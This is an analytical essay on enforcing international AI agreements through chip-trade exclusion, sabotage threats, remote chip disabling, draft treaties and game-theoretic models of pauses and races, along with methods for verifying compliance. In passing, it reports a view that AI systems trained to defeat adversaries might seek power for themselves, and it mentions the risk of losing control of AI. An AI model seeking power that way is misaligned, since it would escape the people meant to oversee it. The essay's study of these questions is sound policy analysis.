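In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues borrowed this idea partly from the FATF. A violator would lose its certificate and face these restrictions from every member.

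Trager and his colleagues suggest that enforcing the trade limits could itself be a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with a violator could lose its own certificate, which would counter the usual temptation to leave enforcement to others. Medieval Iceland had a similar rule against sheltering outlaws. The certification rule might not survive a dispute with a very large economy, because members would have to choose between losing that trade and expelling one another for continuing it.

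In 2025 Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement as a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It focuses on the benefit that is easiest to withhold, access to advanced chips. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the chips. China could qualify, so the agreement could give it access that members could later threaten to remove. The United States would first have to end its policy of denying China its best chips regardless of how well China regulates its companies.

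Amodei starts from the opposite assumption. He proposes a coalition of like-minded democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would test AI systems to compatible standards, defend one another against attacks that use AI, and reject AI-powered repression. They would also share economic benefits, for example by aligning their approval of new medicines so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner. The coalition would later admit other countries prepared to meet its standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

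This follows the same logic as Nordhaus's climate club, with chips instead of tariffs. The coalition would produce valuable club goods and could deny them to outsiders with only modest losses to itself. But the essay focuses on persuading countries to join and proposes no penalty for members that break the rules. Its proposal also gives China little reason to restrain itself soon, because China would have to change its system of government before it could expect any chips, and few governments would do that to get them.

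Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a coalition could neither verify what happens outside it nor make outsiders feel bound by its rules. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and non-members alike, so inspectors need access wherever the danger arises, including places that members do not trust. Ryan points out that governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as friends. He proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification and that a broadly representative body have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

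As Ryan rightly says, a country outside the coalition has no duty to admit the coalition's inspectors. But a treaty open to everyone does not guarantee access either. Iran remains a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still keeps inspectors away from its bombed sites. Ryan also acknowledges that verification has proved difficult for biological weapons, where ten years of negotiations collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. He does not explain what his proposed body could withhold from a great power that ignored it, whereas a smaller coalition would at least control the chips.

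### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals rely on threats and offer no benefit that members could withhold. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, which needs no treaty and so involves no membership that a state could lose. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. Each state would hold back because it knew its rivals would do this.

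Sabotage could stop a violation rather than only punish it, which matters because a state that won the AI race might no longer care about punishment. But sabotage, like bombing a nuclear programme, deters much less if it only delays the violator.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect the threat of sabotage only to delay AI progress. Large data centres are visible targets, but progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, which sabotage would not stop. As those improve, developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced systems without such large facilities. The threat might therefore protect other states for some years and then weaken.

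Their greater worry is escalation. A state that fears sabotage will guard its projects more closely and may use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own software. If cyberattacks and covert operations stopped working, its rivals would be left with missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre, wrongly believing that a rival was training a dangerous system there, and risk nuclear war. Deterrence also requires both sides to believe that their rivals see advanced AI as a mortal danger and would act on that view. A government that does not itself take the danger seriously will not expect an attack.

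Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states in such a standoff would want AI systems that are good at defeating an adversary, and that systems trained this way might be more inclined to seek power for themselves. They weigh these dangers against the extra time for research on controlling AI and the possibility that an unrestrained race could also lead to war. They cannot say which danger is greater, and they leave open whether states should pursue deterrence at all. They are more confident about international agreements, but concede that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing them beyond severe economic sanctions.

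### Plan A: destroying what the agreement made possible

One such proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), recommends a deal called Plan A. Under it, the United States and China would delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) from about 2030 to 2040. Governments would open their research to each other and stop short of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They would keep building data centres, because more computing power would help researchers develop AI that is easier to understand.

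Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why the new data centres are also dangerous. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

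Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new capacity. In the scenario, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres are in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the violator's data centres, which is meant to return both countries roughly to where they were before the deal.

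The messages are a form of exclusion because they would withdraw capacity that the agreement had made possible. Unlike an export ban, they would disable chips that the violator already had. Destroying the data centres would be force, although the other side would have deliberately left them exposed. Plan A is therefore meant to make exclusion as fast as a military strike, with a strike held in reserve.

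Forethought doubts that the threat would work. A violation would have to be detected within days or even hours, while the violator used millions of AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. The violator might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend its data centres. If there were more than two leading powers, some would have to rely on a rival to carry out the threat for them.

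The most serious doubt is whether the injured state would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States broke the deal. China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own in return, or it could hold back, keep its data centres and join the race. Under Plan A's assumptions for 2040, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States if it held back. It would have only a tenth as much if both countries were reduced to the reserves that neither could destroy. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing the violation, and the United States could foresee this.

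A violator with chip factories and robots could quickly rebuild its data centres, so the other side would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and by the 2030s these might make up most of the economy. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe faced the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then ruin two economies before anyone had time to intervene. Its other suggestion, limiting the growth of computing power from the start so that there is less to destroy, is safer.

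In his interview, Kokotajlo puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. He says that even if they did, there would be about a 15 percent risk that AI caused a catastrophe.

### From trade denial to force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, combines exclusion and force in a single sequence. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some of the stronger models of 2025 needed. Governments would also move into monitored buildings every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

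The first thing an AI agreement could withhold from a violator is trade. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft written for the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the institute's leaders, would normally allow sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to non-members. It calls for closer scrutiny of chipmaking equipment sales, even between members, because a buyer might later leave the treaty and keep the equipment.

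If one member suspects another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If the treaty's executive council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, order closer monitoring or require the violator to give up its chips.

Members may use cyber or military operations against a project to build superintelligence, whether or not the country responsible has joined. Except in an emergency, they must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack must be proportionate, limit harm to civilians and stop once the project stops. The last condition gives the target a reason to yield, which Schelling thought essential to any threat meant to compel.

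The order resembles the UN Charter's and would bias any later comparison of force with exclusion in the same way. The draft treaty's justification of early attacks as self-defence is also open to dispute, because the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not count training an AI system as an armed attack.

The two drafts differ on who rules on violations. In the related treaty, a council of fifteen would decide by majority vote, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. In the November agreement, the council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. The other could still impose sanctions or attack without the council's approval, although the council would review any use of force afterwards. Joint penalties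 would therefore be easiest to block in a dispute between the United States and China, which is the dispute that matters most, and each government would have to decide alone whether to act.

The November agreement is also meant to stop a state from escaping punishment by leaving. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, whereas North Korea gave one day's notice when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that time, the other members could make sure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. That state would be obliged to cooperate, but a government that had decided to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse.

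## Would exclusion deter when the prize is decisive?

The earlier worked example can show how far the prospect of a decisive advantage weakens each threat.

### Adding a decisive prize to the example

In that example, exclusion cost a violator 36 and an attack cost it 100. Now let the prize for cheating be worth 200, and let *r* be the chance that the other members respond before the violator has won it. A later response costs the violator nothing, since by then it no longer needs the others and can defend itself against them. If the others rely on exclusion, a government will comply only if

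*g* < *p* × *e* × *r* × *V*

If they rely on force, *q* and *H* take the place of *e* and *V*.

Exclusion cannot deter this government by itself. Even if detection, exclusion and a timely response were all certain, the government would give up 36 to gain 200. The threat of an attack that only does 100 in harm fails for the same reason. But if the attack also destroys the project, the government loses the prize too, for a total loss of 300. That threat deters if *p* × *q* × *r* is at least two thirds.

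| Response, if it comes in time | Violator's loss | Combined probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 36 | Cannot deter |
| Attack that leaves the project intact | 100 | Cannot deter |
| Exclusion that also stops the project | 236 | 85% |
| Attack that destroys the project | 300 | 67% |
| Exclusion and an attack that destroys the project | 336 | 60% |

Only a response that takes the prize away has any chance of deterring here. One country could do this without violence by disabling the other's chips, which the encrypted messages in Plan A would allow. The third row shows this case. Delaying the project is not enough. If an attack set it back five years, the prize would still be worth 118 today, so the violator would lose only 182 even if the attack were certain.

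The two-thirds requirement is demanding, since detection, attack and timeliness would each need a probability of about 87 percent if they were equally likely. The original example had a 10 percent chance of attack, and history suggests that the chance is low when the target is a great power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons, which they could now use to answer an attack.

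War could also break out for other reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. A government that expects war whether or not it cheats has less reason to comply, just as Putin had less reason to hold back if he expected new sanctions anyway.

### When cheating restarts a dangerous race

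The only risk to a violator considered so far is how others might respond. If an AI race could end in disaster for everyone, a state that breaks the agreement to race also endangers itself.

Suppose the violator would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and is sure to beat its rival otherwise. It would then comply if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in six. If it had only an even chance of winning, a risk above one in eleven would be enough, even ignoring the harm it would suffer if its rival won. Nobody has to decide to punish the violator, so this deterrent avoids the usual doubts about *e* and *q*. But it works only if the violator believes in the danger and expects its rival to hold back as long as the violator does too.

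Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of AI chips with built-in monitoring, use a simple model of this kind. They value mutual restraint at 1, winning a race safely at 1.5, and either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state with a probability *w* of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × *w* from cheating, so it complies as long as *w* is below 74 percent. Fast detection keeps *w* down because the rival starts racing again before the violator has built much of a lead.

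If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating pays for any state that puts its chance of winning above 56 percent, rather than 75 percent. Raising the risk of catastrophe to one third would restore the 75 percent threshold. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than it is in the model.

Chips that automatically block forbidden work would make violations harder than inspections would. But a state that secretly found a way round the block would gain a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

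### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long two rival countries could keep up a verified pause in AI development. Under the pause, both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research. If one country secretly resumes development and its rival finds out in time, the rival resumes too.

That is the only penalty. It counts as exclusion because the violator loses its rival's restraint, which only the agreement provided. But the agreement has just two members, so excluding one also ends it for the other.

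The model assigns a value to each possible outcome:

| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It cheats and its rival does not respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival cheats | 20% | 0.6 |

A country gains 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if its rival responds in time, so it is better off complying if the chance of a timely response is at least 32 percent. That threshold is much lower than the two thirds in the earlier example because Gan's countries value mutual restraint almost as highly as winning. The threat is also credible, since a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

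The next question is how much time a country would have to respond to cheating. At the start of the pause, one country is six months behind the other. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated immediately and the leader made no progress. At first, 81 percent of its progress would come from the leader's ideas, but it would have less to copy as it closed the gap.

But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster, even though its systems are no more capable than before. Inspectors then have less time to find the violation, and faster inspection costs more.

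| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for them.

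These inputs are illustrative. Gan notes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the monitoring costs are also hypothetical. The following table shows how much the date depends on these inputs.

| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never begins |
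| The injured country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The agreement also makes the follower match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never begins |
| The countries are equally advanced, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equally advanced, and a six-month lead is decisive | It never begins |

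The direction of these effects is more useful than the dates. An agreement lasts longer if monitoring is cheap and the response is quick, and it is harder to sustain between close competitors. Limiting the growth of computing power would also help it last, which supports Forethought's suggestion for Plan A.

Even at the 32 percent threshold, where the model predicts cooperation, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Gan assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, but in the model's own projection the leader resumes after a 36-month pause and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that level matters, the follower has much less to gain by cheating.

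A very dangerous race can also make the penalty less credible. Gan takes the pace of AI progress from a scenario in which a race at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the countries are no longer willing to pay for monitoring after 10.4 months.

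### Why other models disagree

In Gan's model, two countries can choose to pause together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) instead models a race already under way and finds that even an enormous shared danger would not stop it.

In Tan's model, each of two states can be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task people can) or let the other go first. A catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever caused it. Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 200, deployment subtracts 20, a catastrophe subtracts 1,000, and the system has a 70 percent chance of being safe. The state that goes first expects 140 − 300 − 20, or −180. The state that waits expects −300. Each therefore prefers to go first, although it expects a net loss from doing so. If a catastrophe subtracted 10,000, both results would be 2,700 lower and each state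 would still prefer to go first.

Concern about safety can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its rival's system has only a 60 percent chance of being safe, it expects to lose 400 by waiting. This state has more reason to go first when the possible catastrophe is worse.

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. If both could reliably hold back, and holding back was worth 0, neither would choose to lose 180. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would make both hold back, because it would leave the prize unchanged. But Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts before the race. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from dangerous AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

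Tan thinks monitoring would help while both states were far from success but could backfire near the end, because a state that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore proposes sharing the prize, which would reduce the advantage of going first. But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share despite having promised to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make such promises believable. It concludes that this would be hard if rivals were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, but more feasible if they were unsure.

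Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, rivals would have cause to attack before it was finished. A system strong enough to defeat any army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, it would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

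Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two values, but their text describes this version.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They therefore think imperfect inspections would be enough and an agreement would need little enforcement.

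One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how fragile this is. If the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its system, but a 20 percent risk that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. Katzke and Futerman also count war among the dangers that discourage racing, so their argument is poor evidence that an agreement could do without the threat of force.

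*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the cost of losing control can vary. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and a temporary pause carries none. The thresholds below come from applying the paper's formulas to two equally advanced states. Each gives the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

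| Assumptions | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Each pauses whatever the other does if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but who will win is less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. When one state is clearly ahead, it may also pause for safety while the other keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. They concede that competition still dominates, so these signs are weak evidence that governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify a pause.

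The models differ mainly in two assumptions:

| Model | Is mutual restraint possible? | Is winning alone better than mutual restraint? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Yes, with monitoring | Yes | Cooperation until monitoring costs too much |
| Tan | No, the race is under way | The model does not compare them | A race, however great the shared danger |
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes | No | Cooperation with little enforcement |
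| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | It depends on the cost of losing control | A race, a pause or a question of trust |

An agreement can affect the first assumption, because inspections give each side reason to believe the other is holding back. The second depends on whether governments believe they could lose control of AI. If they doubt it, the shared danger will do little to deter them.

### Does AI resemble the cases where exclusion worked?

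In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear historical case in which great powers held back from a potent military technology that had no ready substitute. But several conditions distinguish the cases where exclusion worked from those where it failed, and AI differs from the failures in at least one of them.

**Speed.** South Korea and Thailand had years to weigh the loss of trade or foreign banking before they gave in. Italy conquered Ethiopia in seven months, before sanctions could do enough damage. AI looks more like the Italian case. The response window in Gan's main example falls from a year to less than six months, while a ban on chip sales could take years to do much harm. Disabling chips remotely would be fast enough, but governments would have to install the mechanism before any violation.

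On detection, declared data centres compare well with the successful regimes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a statistical test of electricity use catches most disguised training runs within a day. The best evasion method tested remained undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93 percent more computing power to achieve the same training result. By comparison, scientists took about six years to report the renewed rise in CFC-11 emissions.

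Undeclared sites look more like Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, and estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Hiding 100,000 leading chips in one place would be difficult, but nobody could rule it out completely.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. They include security features inside chips, devices that monitor data traffic and power use, and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technical methods. For now, AI resembles the successful cases only where inspectors have access and working equipment.

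Whether an expelled state can get the lost benefits elsewhere depends on what members withhold. China can make some of its own chips and has its own capable models, so if members withheld these, its position would resemble that of India and China before they joined the Montreal Protocol. But if China broke a pause and the United States resumed development in response, no third country could replace the American restraint that China had lost. This is the strongest argument for a penalty like the one in Gan's model. Such a penalty works only if the violator values its rival's restraint and has not yet gained a lead that makes that restraint unnecessary.

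**Dependence.** Most countries cannot develop frontier AI without foreign chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the supply chain has several chokepoints. These countries are in much the same position as the American allies that gave up nuclear weapons programmes or never started them, and a threat to cut off their chips could deter them from trying to join the race. The United States and China are much harder to threaten this way, and both can use the years before a dispute to become more self-sufficient, as some governments did between the wars for fear of a blockade.

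**Number of leading states.** Two states can negotiate a pause more easily than twenty, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder to sustain as more states gain the ability to build superintelligence. But exclusion has worked best in large groups. The Montreal Protocol's members could stop trading with an outsider and go on trading with each other. On this condition, AI resembles the cases where exclusion failed. If the United States and China made an agreement and one excluded the other, it would have no one left to cooperate with. A wider agreement would have more members to impose a penalty, but they would have little left to protect if either leader resumed racing.

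Private companies strengthened several of the successful regimes, as banks did for the FATF's lists and American chemical producers did for the Montreal Protocol. AI companies could play a similar role, since they need suppliers, investors and foreign customers, and those that comply would want their competitors to comply too. Chipmakers have the opposite interest because they would lose sales.

A company might also start a forbidden project without its government's approval. It would keep much of the profit while the whole country faced the penalty, much as coup leaders gain power while suspension mostly hurts other people. The threat would deter the company only if its own government could find the project and stop it. Exclusion would do even less to deter a government-run project with its own chips and no foreign customers.
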